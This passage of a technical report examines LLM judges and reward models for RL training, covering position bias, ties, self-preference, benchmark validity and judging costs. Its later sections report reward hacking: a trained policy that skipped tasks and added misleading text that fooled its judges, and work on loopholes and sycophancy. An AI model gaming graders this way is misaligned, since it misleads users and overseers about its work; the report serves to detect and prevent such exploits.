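| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 0.974 | 2.2% |
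| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.954 | 0.057 | 7.7% | 0.892 | 25.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.917 | 0.004 | 9.5% | 0.901 | 12.1% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.888 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 0.878 | 15.6% |

The two most repeatable judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, also have the strongest position bias. They are the only judges in the study with repeatability above 0.95 and position bias above 0.10. A judge that always picked the first answer would score a perfect 1 for repeatability, so a judge's high score is not evidence that its verdicts are right.

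Norman and colleagues define position bias as how far the first answer's win rate is from one half, but the published values don't quite fit that definition. A judge that flips on 18.9% of pairs and never declares a tie can choose one position at most 59.5% of the time, which would be a bias of 0.095. Qwen's published value of 0.192 looks more like the difference between the two positions' win rates. If so, Qwen chooses one position about 60% of the time, and nearly all of its flips favour that position.

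MiniMax M2.7 changes its verdict almost as often as Qwen when the answers are swapped on MT-Bench, but its position bias is only 0.020, so its flips favor the first answer about as often as the second. It is also the least repeatable judge in the table, so some of its flips probably have nothing to do with order. For training, its errors are closer to random noise.

Position bias becomes random noise too if the program shuffles the answers. It does more harm if the order is related to the content, for example if the program sorts the rollouts by length before pairing them. The JudgeBench flip rates are probably a better guide to training than the MT-Bench rates, because the two answers in each JudgeBench pair come from one model, as rollouts do. Llama's flip rate more than triples from MT-Bench to JudgeBench, while those of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 fall to about 2%.

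Temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical verdicts. *Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026) tested four small judges on 100 pairs. Repeating the same order changed no verdicts, while swapping the order changed between 19 and 47 of them. But in *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a paper about a Tamil language model, Kimi K3 graded the same 100 items four times at temperature 0 and passed 57, 46, 49 and 52 of them. In the last three rounds, 18 items got inconsistent verdicts. Some of the changes could be due to Kimi K3's long reasoning, or to its seeing each reply among other models' replies in shuffled order.

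Judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of judgments, and most of the second ones only confirm the first. In Norman and colleagues' tests, verdicts flipped between orders at an average rate of 9.9% on MT-Bench and 17.3% on JudgeBench. When the two verdicts conflict and neither is a tie, one must be right and the other wrong, so picking an order at random would give the right verdict half the time. Recording a tie avoids rewarding either response on such weak evidence, but it doesn't correct a judge that is wrong in both orders. Shaik and colleagues' judges agreed with the labels only 60% to 69% of the time even on pairs where their verdicts didn't flip.

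For a judge that flips on 2% of pairs, the money for second judgments is probably better spent on more prompts, with the answers in random order. For a judge like Qwen 3 8B, a developer should have it judge both orders or choose another model. Shaik and colleagues also tried to predict flips from a judge's internal activations, so that only risky pairs would need a second judgment. The predictions were better than chance for all four judges, but the study didn't measure how many judgments this method would save.

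The ties that come from conflicting verdicts can be inconsistent with other verdicts. One answer may tie with a second, and the second with a third, even though the first beats the third. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song et al., 2025) found such contradictions or cycles in 15.2% of small sets of answers judged by Llama-3.1-70B. Using the model's token probabilities to settle the conflicts cut the rate to 4.4%. Pointwise judging avoids cycles because every answer gets a number, but in the same study the scores conflicted with pairwise verdicts on 23.3% of pairs. Using expected ratings on a finer scale reduced this to 14.9%.

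### Ties within a group

A pointwise judge that makes no outright mistakes may still give too little information, because it scores several rollouts the same. Zhang and colleagues give the example of eight rollouts with rewards of 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.6 and 0. Of the 28 possible pairs, 15 (53.6%) are tied. The GRPO advantages are 0.47 for each of the six tied rollouts, −0.28 for the seventh and −2.56 for the last. The policy can therefore learn to avoid the worst answer without learning which of the six best to prefer.

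Zhang and colleagues call a group uniform if all its rewards are equal, in which case the policy learns nothing from it. In their usual set-up, 26% to 38% of pairs were tied, but only 3% to 8% of groups were uniform.

True-or-false checklists produce many ties because they allow few possible totals. Five equally weighted criteria allow six different rewards. If the judge instead rates each criterion from 0 to 10, and the rollout earns that many tenths of the criterion's weight, 51 different rewards are possible.

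### How Zhang and colleagues tested judging formats

Zhang and colleagues trained two small policies, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, using GRPO with eight rollouts per question. The judge was either Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or GPT-oss 20B. One set of runs used about 17,000 medical questions and the other about 16,000 scientific ones, each with its own checklist. The trained policies answered held-out questions from the same sources and questions from the HealthBench and ResearchQA benchmarks. GPT-oss 120B graded the answers from 0 to 1. Two policies, two judges and four tests give 16 comparisons for each change in judging format.

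In the reference format, the judge looked at one criterion per call, wrote a critique, and then answered true or false. Zhang and colleagues changed one element at a time. The table shows average test scores for each judge, calculated from their results:

| Judging format | Qwen2.5-3B as judge | GPT-oss 20B as judge | Better than the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.341 | 0.352 | – |
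| Rating from 0 to 10 | 0.344 | 0.363 | 10 of 16 |
| Verdict without a critique | 0.349 | 0.350 | 8 of 16 |
| Verdict before the critique | 0.359 | 0.353 | 12 of 16 |
| All criteria in one call | 0.329 | 0.348 | 6 of 16 |

The format mattered about as much as which of these two judges was used. With the reference format, switching from the 3-billion-parameter judge to the larger one raised the average by 0.011, and switching the larger judge to ratings raised it by another 0.011. The smaller judge with its verdict first did better than the larger judge with the reference format.

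### Better policies without more accurate verdicts

Ratings produced the better policy in 7 of 8 comparisons with GPT-oss 20B as the judge, but in only 3 of 8 with the smaller judge. The combined 10 of 16 is weak evidence alone, since chance would produce 10 or more about 23% of the time. Many of the differences are also smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy by collecting answers and verdicts during training and comparing the verdicts with those of three stronger models. Ratings did not consistently improve accuracy. They lowered the measured accuracy of GPT-oss 20B in all four combinations of policy and subject, even though it was the judge that benefited most from ratings in training.

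That drop may come partly from how accuracy is measured. A true-or-false verdict gets full credit if it matches the majority of the three models, while a rating loses a tenth of a point for each step away from their average. A rating of 8 therefore counts as 90% accurate when the average is 9, although it may do no harm as a reward. Partial credit may also help explain why ratings looked more repeatable in seven of eight settings. It is safer to conclude that ratings can train better policies without being more accurate.

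Zhang and colleagues suggest that ratings help by separating rollouts that would receive the same true-or-false verdict. Ratings reduced the tie rate in all eight combinations of policy, judge and subject, and reduced the share of uniform groups in seven of them.

But their other results suggest ties are only part of the explanation. When the smaller judge gave its verdict before the critique, ties became more common in all four settings, yet the trained policies scored at least as well as the reference on every test. In medicine, GPT-oss 20B without critiques gave tied rewards to 69% of pairs and identical rewards within 39% of groups, compared with 35% and 6% in the reference format. The resulting policy scored 0.262 and 0.323 on the two medical tests, almost the same as the reference policy's 0.261 and 0.321. The tie rates cover only the first 80 steps of one run, so they may not be representative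 of all of training.

### Critiques and batches

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a mistake in a weak judge's critique can lead to a wrong verdict when the critique comes first. This fits the results, since putting the verdict before the critique helped the smaller judge on all eight tests and made little difference to the larger one.

The advantage over a verdict with no critique is harder to explain. Qwen2.5-3B doesn't reason before it answers, so a critique that comes after the verdict can't affect it. The difference must come from the wording of the prompt or from chance. If the wording explains the difference, a developer could keep the prompt that asks for a critique and stop the judge as soon as it prints the verdict, which would save most of the output tokens.

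Judging all the criteria in one call reduces the number of calls but produces more ties, mainly with the smaller judge. On science questions, that judge's tie rate rose from 32.5% to 57.0% for one policy and from 26.3% to 63.6% for the other, and a quarter to a third of the groups became uniform. It also passed more criteria, especially early and in the middle of the list, so even a pointwise judge can have a position bias. GPT-oss 20B changed much less, and for a judge of that strength, making fewer calls may be worth the small loss.

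Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparisons with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as both policy and judge. Ratings did better than true-or-false verdicts on three of four tests. Putting the verdict before the critique also did better than putting it after on three of the four. Judging all criteria together did better on two tests and worse on two. These comparisons use each run's best validation score, so they are weaker evidence than the main results.

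### Self-preference

A judge may also favour its own writing. This could have happened in the offline data for Apertus 1.5, because the judge, Qwen3-235B-A22B, was also one of the 24 models that wrote the answers. It supplied 21.6% of the chosen answers, more than any other model. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B had a slightly higher average score, 4.69 compared with 4.65, but supplied only 16.2%.

Xu and colleagues say they can't rule out self-preference, and the published figures are not enough to tell whether it occurred. A model with a slightly lower average can win more prompts if its scores vary more. Most of the winning scores were between 4.9 and 5, so tiny differences decided many of the contests. But the judge may have favoured related models as well as itself. Qwen models made up half of the pool and supplied 76% of the chosen answers, though they included several of the strongest models.

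To test for self-preference, a strong judge from another developer could rate the same answers to a random sample of 1,000 prompts. The standard error of a 21.6% share would be about 1.3 points, so a fall to 15% under the second judge would be hard to attribute to chance. If the judges did disagree in this way, people could label the disputed prompts to determine which judge is right. Leaving the judge out of the pool would prevent direct self-preference but would lose many good answers.

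In online judging, the policy writes all the rollouts. If the judge gives higher scores to the policy's general style because it resembles the judge's own, every rollout gets the same bonus, which cancels out within the group. But rollouts closer to the judge's style than others in the group would still score higher, and the policy could drift towards that style.

A similar problem can affect the final evaluation. In Zhang and colleagues' study, GPT-oss 120B graded policies that had trained with GPT-oss 20B as the judge. If the two models share preferences, GPT-oss 20B could look like a better judge than Qwen2.5-3B. Shared preferences are less likely to affect comparisons between formats that use the same judge.

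### What to measure before training

A benchmark can't show how a judge will behave on a particular policy's rollouts. Before training, a developer can sample about eight rollouts for each of a few hundred prompts, have people label some of them, and measure:

- How often the judge agrees with people about which of two rollouts for the same prompt is better, or TPR − FPR if it gives true-or-false verdicts. This is worth checking again during training, since the policy may learn to exploit the judge's errors.
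- How much the scores change when the judge rates the same rollouts at least three times, with the settings planned for training. The changes should be much smaller than the differences between rollouts in a group.
- For a pairwise judge, how often its verdict flips when the answers swap places, and whether the flips favour one position. Norman and colleagues recommend checking that position bias is below 0.10 even when repeatability is above 0.95.
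- The share of tied pairs and the share of uniform groups.
- Whether longer, more heavily formatted or more confident rollouts get higher scores than others that people consider equally good. The same check works for refusals.
- Whether an unrelated judge gives lower scores to the rollouts that most resemble the first judge's own writing.
- Whether the judge's favourite keeps improving, by people's ratings, as it chooses from more rollouts (best-of-N sampling). In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the average gain over a single answer grew from 7.8 points with 4 candidates to 17.2 with 40.

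## Does a higher benchmark score produce a better trained model?

A high benchmark score is good evidence that a judge can pick the best of several finished answers, but weaker evidence that it will train a good policy. Reward models with very low scores do tend to train worse policies. Among those with decent scores, ranking them by benchmark score often gives a different order than ranking them by the quality of the policies they train. In long training runs, the policy can also learn to exploit mistakes by the judge that the benchmark doesn't test for.

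Most of these experiments used reward models, not prompted judges, so their results are only a rough guide to how prompted judges would do.

### Picking the best of several samples

Best-of-N sampling is the easiest use of a judge because the policy doesn't change. Malik and colleagues tested this use with 113 reward models. Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model without any preference training, generated 16 answers to each prompt from seven benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, coding and instruction following. Each reward model selected the answer it scored highest for each prompt. The selected answers' average score across the seven benchmarks correlated at 0.87 with the reward model's average on RewardBench 2.

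Of the six RewardBench 2 categories, Factuality correlated most strongly with the results. Mathematics predicted results on mathematical and coding tasks particularly well. Focus and Ties correlated more weakly, probably because none of the seven benchmarks directly tests those skills.

A correlation of 0.87 is less useful for choosing a judge than it sounds, because the 113 reward models had a wide range of scores and most developers choose among a few strong candidates. If the spread of the candidates' scores is a fraction $u$ of the full spread, the expected correlation is

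$$r' = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

With $r = 0.87$ and $u = 1/3$, this gives a correlation of 0.51. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the candidate with the higher benchmark score would be the better selector about 67% of the time, compared with 84% across the full range.

*Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares two judges with the same RewardBench 2 average, 74.8%. Both started as Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct. One learned only from whether its verdicts were correct, while the other learned from people's written reasons for their preferences. Each judge ran knockout tournaments among eight answers to creative-writing prompts, and Claude Sonnet 5 compared the winners with reference answers. Winners picked by the judge trained on written reasons won 61.2% of these comparisons, and those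 picked by the other judge won 55.6%.

The two judges had equal averages, but the second scored 6 to 7 points higher on Factuality and Focus and 5 to 6 points lower on Mathematics and Safety. It seems reasonable that the judge with the better Focus score also picked better stories, but the evidence is weak because a gap of 5.6 points would need about 600 independent prompts to be statistically significant, and Hong and colleagues give no confidence intervals. They tested selection because training a policy with each judge would have required several full runs.

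### Agreement across prompts and within them

Some measures of agreement make a judge look much better at picking the best answer than it is. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many developers would consider acceptable. But it picked the best answer only 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

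Landesberg measures the benefit of selection as

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{quality of the judge's pick} - \text{quality of a random pick}}{\text{quality of the best answer} - \text{quality of a random pick}}$$

If a random pick averages 0.60, the best answer averages 0.80 and the judge's pick averages 0.64, recovery is 20%. GPT-5's recovery was 21.0%.

The main reason is that some prompts get better answers than others from every model. A judge that notices this will agree with the reference scores overall, even if it can't tell which answer to a given prompt is best. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. The overall correlation splits into two parts:

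$$r = \sqrt{0.74 \times 0.81}\; r_{\text{between}} + \sqrt{0.26 \times 0.19}\; r_{\text{within}}$$

Here $r_{\text{between}}$ is the correlation between the prompts' average scores, and $r_{\text{within}}$ is the correlation after subtracting those averages. Landesberg reports 0.27 for $r_{\text{within}}$, which implies that $r_{\text{between}}$ is about 0.53. The between-prompt term contributes 0.41 to the overall correlation, and the within-prompt term only 0.06. A judge with no ability to compare answers to the same prompt could still have an overall correlation of 0.41.

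Ties made the problem worse. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same score in two-thirds of pairs. In a separate test on 7,000 pairs, having GPT-5 compare answers directly reduced ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. That test included 500 easy pairs with a deliberately bad answer, which raised the recovery figures. The gain was less reliable when the judge had to choose among four answers with a limited number of comparisons.

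The judge may not be the only cause of the low recovery. At least three of the four answers to each prompt came from versions of Llama 3.3 70B, so they were probably close in quality, and any noise in the reference scores would lower even a perfect judge's recovery.

Landesberg didn't train any policies, but the same distinction applies to training. GRPO subtracts each prompt's average reward, so only the judge's ability to compare answers to the same prompt can help the policy. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 or JudgeBench measures this ability because each item compares answers to one prompt, while a correlation or agreement score calculated over single ratings from many prompts mostly doesn't measure it.

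### Nine policies judged by people

LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* describes an experiment, part of Preference Proxy Evaluations, that tested nine reward models by training a policy with each. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model chose its preferred answers from this pool to form a training set for DPO. The nine trained policies then competed with three unmodified Llama models on Chatbot Arena, which LMArena runs, and users cast 12,190 votes comparing their answers.

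The table gives each reward model's accuracy on the two halves of the benchmark and the Arena score of the policy it trained. The accuracy on human votes covers only hard prompts.

| Reward model | Accuracy on human votes | Accuracy on correctness | Policy's Arena score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 69% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 60% | 1204 |
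| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 64% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 61% | 1189 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 56% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 63% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 61% | 1172 |

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 1178 without the extra training, so four of the nine reward models failed to improve it. Each Arena score has a margin of error of about 10 points. The best policy scored 44 points higher than the worst, so it would win about 56% of votes between the two.

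Larger reward models did not reliably produce better policies. The 340-billion-parameter reward model produced the lowest-scoring policy, and the 7-billion-parameter version of InternLM2 produced a better policy than the 20-billion-parameter version.

Benchmark accuracy was a better guide, though far from perfect. The correlation with the Arena scores, calculated from the table, is 0.71 for accuracy on human votes and 0.60 for accuracy on correctness. With only nine reward models, the 95% confidence interval for the first figure runs from about 0.08 to 0.93. Accuracy on human votes was also the best predictor in LMArena's own analysis, partly because votes from the same website decided the final scores. When LMArena adjusted those scores for answer style, the correlations with human-vote accuracy fell slightly, while those with correctness didn't change.

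A reward model's accuracy at ranking whole chatbots had almost no correlation with the quality of the model trained on its rewards. For example, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranked chatbots on hard prompts better than the other eight reward models did, but it was the least accurate on single pairs of responses. The policy trained with it was no better than the untrained model. A judge that ranks chatbots well may therefore be a poor choice for training.

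LMArena also found that a reward model's results in its weaker categories predicted the trained policy's performance better than its average did, with a correlation of up to 0.80 for accuracy. LMArena suggests that training can exploit a weakness in any one area. The finding supports setting a minimum score for each category, but 0.80 was the highest of many correlations LMArena tried, and its confidence interval runs from about 0.29 to 0.96.

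### Reinforcement learning with 17 reward models

Malik and colleagues trained policies with PPO, using 17 reward models with a range of RewardBench 2 scores. The starting model was again Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks before PPO. A version that its developers had trained with DPO averaged 60.3.

The weakest reward models trained worse policies, but among those that scored from 49.8% to 68.5% on RewardBench 2, the score made little difference. They all trained policies about as good as the DPO version, and the best policy was slightly better. Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each run, so these figures would not show any decline later in training.

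The similar results depended on the reward model and policy having the same lineage. Tulu 3 8B SFT and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct share a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, but different organisations did the later training. When Malik and colleagues used reward models built on the Instruct version to train the Tulu policy, the results were much worse. Some of the highest-scoring reward models on RewardBench 2 didn't improve the policy at all. Reducing the penalty for moving away from the starting policy didn't fix the problem. Reward models also did worse when they were trained on different prompts from the policy, though lineage had the larger effect.

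The experiment included only reward models with the same tokenizer as the policy, so it doesn't show what happens when the reward model comes from a completely different family. In LMArena's experiment, which mixed families, a shared origin was neither necessary nor sufficient for improving the policy. InternLM2-7B-Reward trained the third-best Llama policy, while Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which has the same base model as the policy, failed to improve it.

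The training algorithm may explain the difference. PPO uses an extra network to estimate the expected reward, and developers often start it as a copy of the reward model. A lineage mismatch could make its early estimates poor. DPO and GRPO have no such network, and a prompted judge can't supply one. Malik and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but the lineage problem is probably less serious for a developer who uses GRPO with a prompted judge.

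### The Skywork reversal

Melikidze and colleagues found a reward model that did much better than their prompted judges on RewardBench 2 but trained worse policies. They compared four candidates before choosing one to label their preference data:

| RewardBench 2 category | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-235B-A22B | Llama-3.3-70B | Skywork-Reward-V2-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 78.7% | 85.1% | 69.2% | 84.4% |
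| Focus | 84.0% | 79.2% | 75.3% | 98.3% |
| Mathematics | 71.0% | 68.9% | 68.3% | 77.0% |
| Precise instruction following | 34.3% | 36.9% | 43.7% | 65.6% |
| Safety | 84.4% | 93.1% | 80.6% | 96.7% |
| Ties | 86.3% | 83.3% | 86.6% | 81.2% |
| **Average** | 73.1% | 74.4% | 70.6% | 83.9% |

The Skywork model, with only 8 billion parameters, averaged 9.5 points higher than the best prompted judge. However, Melikidze and colleagues say that using its scores to label the data caused "significant degradation" in the fine-tuned policies. They chose Qwen3-235B-A22B instead.

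This is a useful warning, but the evidence is limited. Melikidze and colleagues mention the result in one sentence about early experiments, without giving figures or the number of runs. They also successfully used a smaller Skywork model elsewhere in the project to help predict which pairs of answers were worth labelling.

The reversal may have occurred because the answers came from 30 models of very different quality. If the labelling rule picks the highest-scoring of 30 answers, it will tend to pick ones that the reward model overrates. RewardBench 2 usually has only four answers to each prompt, so such errors are less likely to affect its scores. The Skywork model's score on Ties, the lowest of the four models, may also mean that it had stronger arbitrary preferences, but the differences are small. The different scales of the scores probably don't explain the reversal, because DPO uses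 only the order of the two answers.

Another result from the same project shows that label precision can matter little for DPO. One rule used no judge and instead paired an answer from Qwen3-32B with one from Qwen3-0.6B, assuming that the larger model's answer was better. Policies trained on these pairs gained 0.137 on average, compared with 0.111 for policies trained on pairs of the answers a judge scored highest and lowest.

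The pairs that trained the best DPO policy were the worst of nine datasets for training a reward model. That reward model gained only 0.100 on RewardBench 2, while the other eight gained 0.224 to 0.339. The DPO policy's advantage came largely from one chat benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, and disappeared with two other preference-training algorithms. Still, the DPO result suggests that a clear difference in quality between the two answers can matter more than a precise judge.

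### Rewards that barely vary

Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the rewards are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy very slowly if its rewards barely vary over that policy's answers. A less accurate reward model whose rewards vary more can do better.

The reason is in the gradient, the direction in which training changes the policy's parameters $\theta$. For a policy that maximises its expected reward, the gradient for a prompt $x$ is

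$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y) - \bar{r})\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)\big]$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average reward for the prompt. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits its size:

$$\big\|\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r]\big\| \;\leq\; \sqrt{\text{Var}(r)}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)\big\|^2}$$

If the rewards are nearly equal, their variance is close to zero and so is the gradient. Accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the rewards are, because it depends only on their order.

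Suppose four answers have true qualities of 1, 2, 3 and 4. One judge scores them 4.50, 4.51, 4.52 and 4.53, which is the correct order. A second judge scores them 2, 4, 3 and 5, so it gets one of the six pairs wrong. Training improves true quality at a rate roughly proportional to the covariance between reward and quality. This covariance is 0.0125 for the first judge and 1.0 for the second, so the less accurate judge would train the policy about 80 times faster.

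A developer could correct this example by multiplying the first judge's scores by 100. But in a real training run, rewards may vary a lot for some prompts and very little for others, so no single multiplier works for all of them. The prompts whose rewards vary most then dominate the updates. If the training objective penalizes moving away from the starting policy, that penalty can outweigh small differences in reward.

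The argument applies less directly to GRPO and DPO, because neither depends on the overall scale of the rewards. With GRPO, the first judge in the example would be the better teacher, unless noise or ties hid the small differences between its scores.

The variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. A reward model can separate one policy's answers clearly but give nearly equal scores to another's, so it may suit the first policy and not the second. This might help explain the effect of lineage in the PPO experiments, but Malik and colleagues don't report the variances needed to test this.

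More variation helps only if it reflects the intended standard. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) describes training a system that retrieves documents to answer questions. With a reward that the system rarely earned, only about 6.5% of GRPO groups had a useful gradient. An easily computed reward based on retrieval measures fixed this but didn't make the system better at its task. Adding a rubric based on experts' knowledge was the only change that improved retrieval in both settings tested. Two judges that hadn't seen the rubric also gave the lowest ratings to answers from the system trained on retrieval measures alone.

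### When the policy learns to exploit the judge

The best evidence on long training runs comes from Liu and colleagues. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as the reference standard. It scored about 164,000 answers on a scale from 0 to 9, and they fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models as judges to reproduce those scores. Some judges gave only a score, while others also learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning and reasoned before scoring.

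The judges then supplied rewards for training three policies (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct) with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. At intervals, the training judge and gpt-oss-120b, the reference standard, scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts. A policy is improving by the reference standard if both scores rise, but exploiting its training judge if only that judge's score rises.

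When the training judge didn't reason, its scores kept rising, and most policies eventually received close to the maximum of 9. The reference scores rose at first and then fell sharply. Larger judges generally delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, but these scores fell with every judge from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. A penalty for moving away from the starting policy didn't prevent the fall.

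Both scores rose with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter judges that reasoned. The reference scores improved slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. A developer who looked only at these curves would conclude that reasoning had solved the problem.

But when Liu and colleagues read the answers from one of these policies, a Llama model trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge, they found that it had learned to deceive the reference judge too. In the more than 100 answers they inspected, the model consistently avoided the task and added misleading text that led the judge to give a high score. They rewrote the reference judge's instructions several times to counter the trick, without success.

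The trick also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. On the creative-writing section of Arena-Hard-V2, GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. The policy, which has 8 billion parameters, thus scored higher than Gemini 2.5, which got 85.2%. On the hard-prompts section, the policy scored only 39.1%, but a Llama policy trained with a pairwise reasoning judge scored 86.2%, close to OpenAI's o3.

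Gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 both come from OpenAI, so they may share weaknesses that another developer's judge would not have. Both also date from 2025, and newer judges may resist these particular tricks, although a policy trained for long enough against a newer judge could find other tricks. The two Qwen policies reached different scores on Arena-Hard, so the starting policy also seems to matter.

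### Agreement didn't predict the outcome

Liu and colleagues measured how closely each judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b before training any policies. The table shows this agreement as Krippendorff's alpha times 100, along with what happened to the reference scores during training:

| Judge | Agreement | Reference scores of the policies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning, with a rubric for each prompt | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
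| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning learned without gpt-oss-120b's examples | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| Qwen3-8B, very short reasoning | 79.9 | Fell more severely |

Policies trained with the highest-agreement judge learned to exploit it, while policies trained with a lower-agreement judge less than a third its size in parameters kept improving by the reference standard. Two judges had almost identical agreement, 86.0 and 85.9, but training with them led to opposite outcomes. The judges differed mainly in whether they had learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning.

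The measure itself may be part of the explanation. Liu and colleagues calculated agreement over single ratings of answers to many different prompts, so their measure has the weakness that Landesberg describes. Some of the 89.7 may reflect a shared view of which prompts get good answers, which does not help GRPO. The answers in the test also came from ordinary models that had not been trained against the judge. Agreement on those answers is weak evidence of how well the judge would rate the strange answers that appear only after hundreds of training steps.

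The result doesn't show that the reasoning judges trained better policies in the usual sense. A judge that imitates the reference model's reasoning probably also copies many of its blind spots. Policies that exploit these shared blind spots get high scores from both judges, while the reference judge catches policies that exploit other errors. Exploiting the shared blind spots may be more dangerous because the evaluation doesn't detect it, though both kinds of exploitation are equally bad for a user who asked for an essay and got a misleading excuse.

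A developer therefore needs a check that doesn't depend on models similar to the judge. The simplest is to have people read a sample of answers at regular intervals, which is how Liu and colleagues discovered the problem. A sudden jump in the reward, like the one after 700 to 1,000 steps, is a good reason to read more answers.

Optimising against a judge can cause similar damage even when the model's parameters don't change. *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026) tested a system that proposes hypotheses about machine-learning experiments whose results are already known. An optimiser adjusted the system's harness, the instructions and code around the model, to get higher scores from a judge. The scores rose, but the share of hypotheses that were true fell by 46% to 68%. A second judge rated the new hypotheses as more novel but lower in quality,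 so its total score barely changed. Comparing the two judges' scores would therefore have given some warning. The result comes from one run of the optimiser, and other runs might differ.

### Testing for exploits before training

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) describes a way to test judges for exploitable errors before training. The developer gives the judge examples of known exploits and measures how often it accepts them, using the same settings as in training. A weakness matters only if the policy produces the exploit often enough to get rewarded for it. The expected number of rewarded exploits at each training step is

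$$n \times p \times \text{FPR}$$

where $n$ is the number of rollouts per step, $p$ is the share of them that contain the exploit, and FPR is the judge's false positive rate on that exploit. In the study, an exploit that appeared in 4% of rollouts and fooled the judge 10% of the time would earn about one reward per step, or 300 over a 300-step run. That was roughly the number at which a policy had learned to exploit another judge with a deliberate flaw.

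The formula shows why rare errors matter more in large runs. Training the smaller Apertus model used 3,072 rollouts per step. An exploit that appeared in one in 1,000 of them and fooled the judge 10% of the time would earn a reward about once every three steps. Each reward makes the exploit a little more common, so the rate could grow. However, the test can only cover exploits that the developer already knows about.

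Another approach is to correct the judge with a small number of expert labels, but it matters which answers the experts label. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) reports that, in experiments on clinical note writing and sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear), correcting the judge with labelled answers from the starting policy didn't reduce reward hacking. Labelling answers chosen to cover what the policy might produce after training did help. One way to get these answers is to fine-tune a model against a modified version of the reward and sample from it. A developer who checks a judge only on the starting policy's rollouts could therefore miss the errors that later do the most damage.

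## What does a large mixture-of-experts judge cost, and how much judging does a run need?

A large mixture-of-experts judge is expensive mainly because it needs so much memory. It can do less arithmetic per token than a much smaller dense model and still need several times as many nodes. The number of judgments matters as much as the choice of judge, because the same training run can need three million judgments or nearly ninety million, depending on how the developer sets up the scoring.

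### Counting the judgments

The number of requests to the judge over a whole run is

$$N = S \times P \times G \times A \times O$$

where $S$ is the number of training steps, $P$ the prompts per step, $G$ the rollouts per prompt, $A$ the aspects or criteria that the judge scores in separate requests, and $O$ the number of orders. Pointwise judging has only one order. If the judge compares every pair, $G(G-1)/2$ takes the place of $G$, and $O$ is 2 when the judge sees each pair both ways round.

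The first three rows of the table use the settings that Xu and colleagues report for Apertus 1.5. The last three show what the 8-billion-parameter run would have needed with other kinds of scoring.

| Scoring | Answers to score | Requests per answer or pair | Total requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, online | 948 × 256 × 12 | 1 | 2.9 million |
| 70B, online | 474 × 512 × 8 | 1 | 1.9 million |
| Offline | 6,235,908 | 4 | 24.9 million |
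| 8B with four aspects | 948 × 256 × 12 | 4 | 11.6 million |
| 8B with every pair | 948 × 256 × 66 pairs | 2 | 32.0 million |
| 8B with 30 criteria | 948 × 256 × 12 | 30 | 87.4 million |

Thirty criteria per checklist is a realistic number. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) trained on medical questions with 32 prompts per step and 8 rollouts per prompt. Grading those 256 rollouts against their checklists took about 7,700 judge requests per step.

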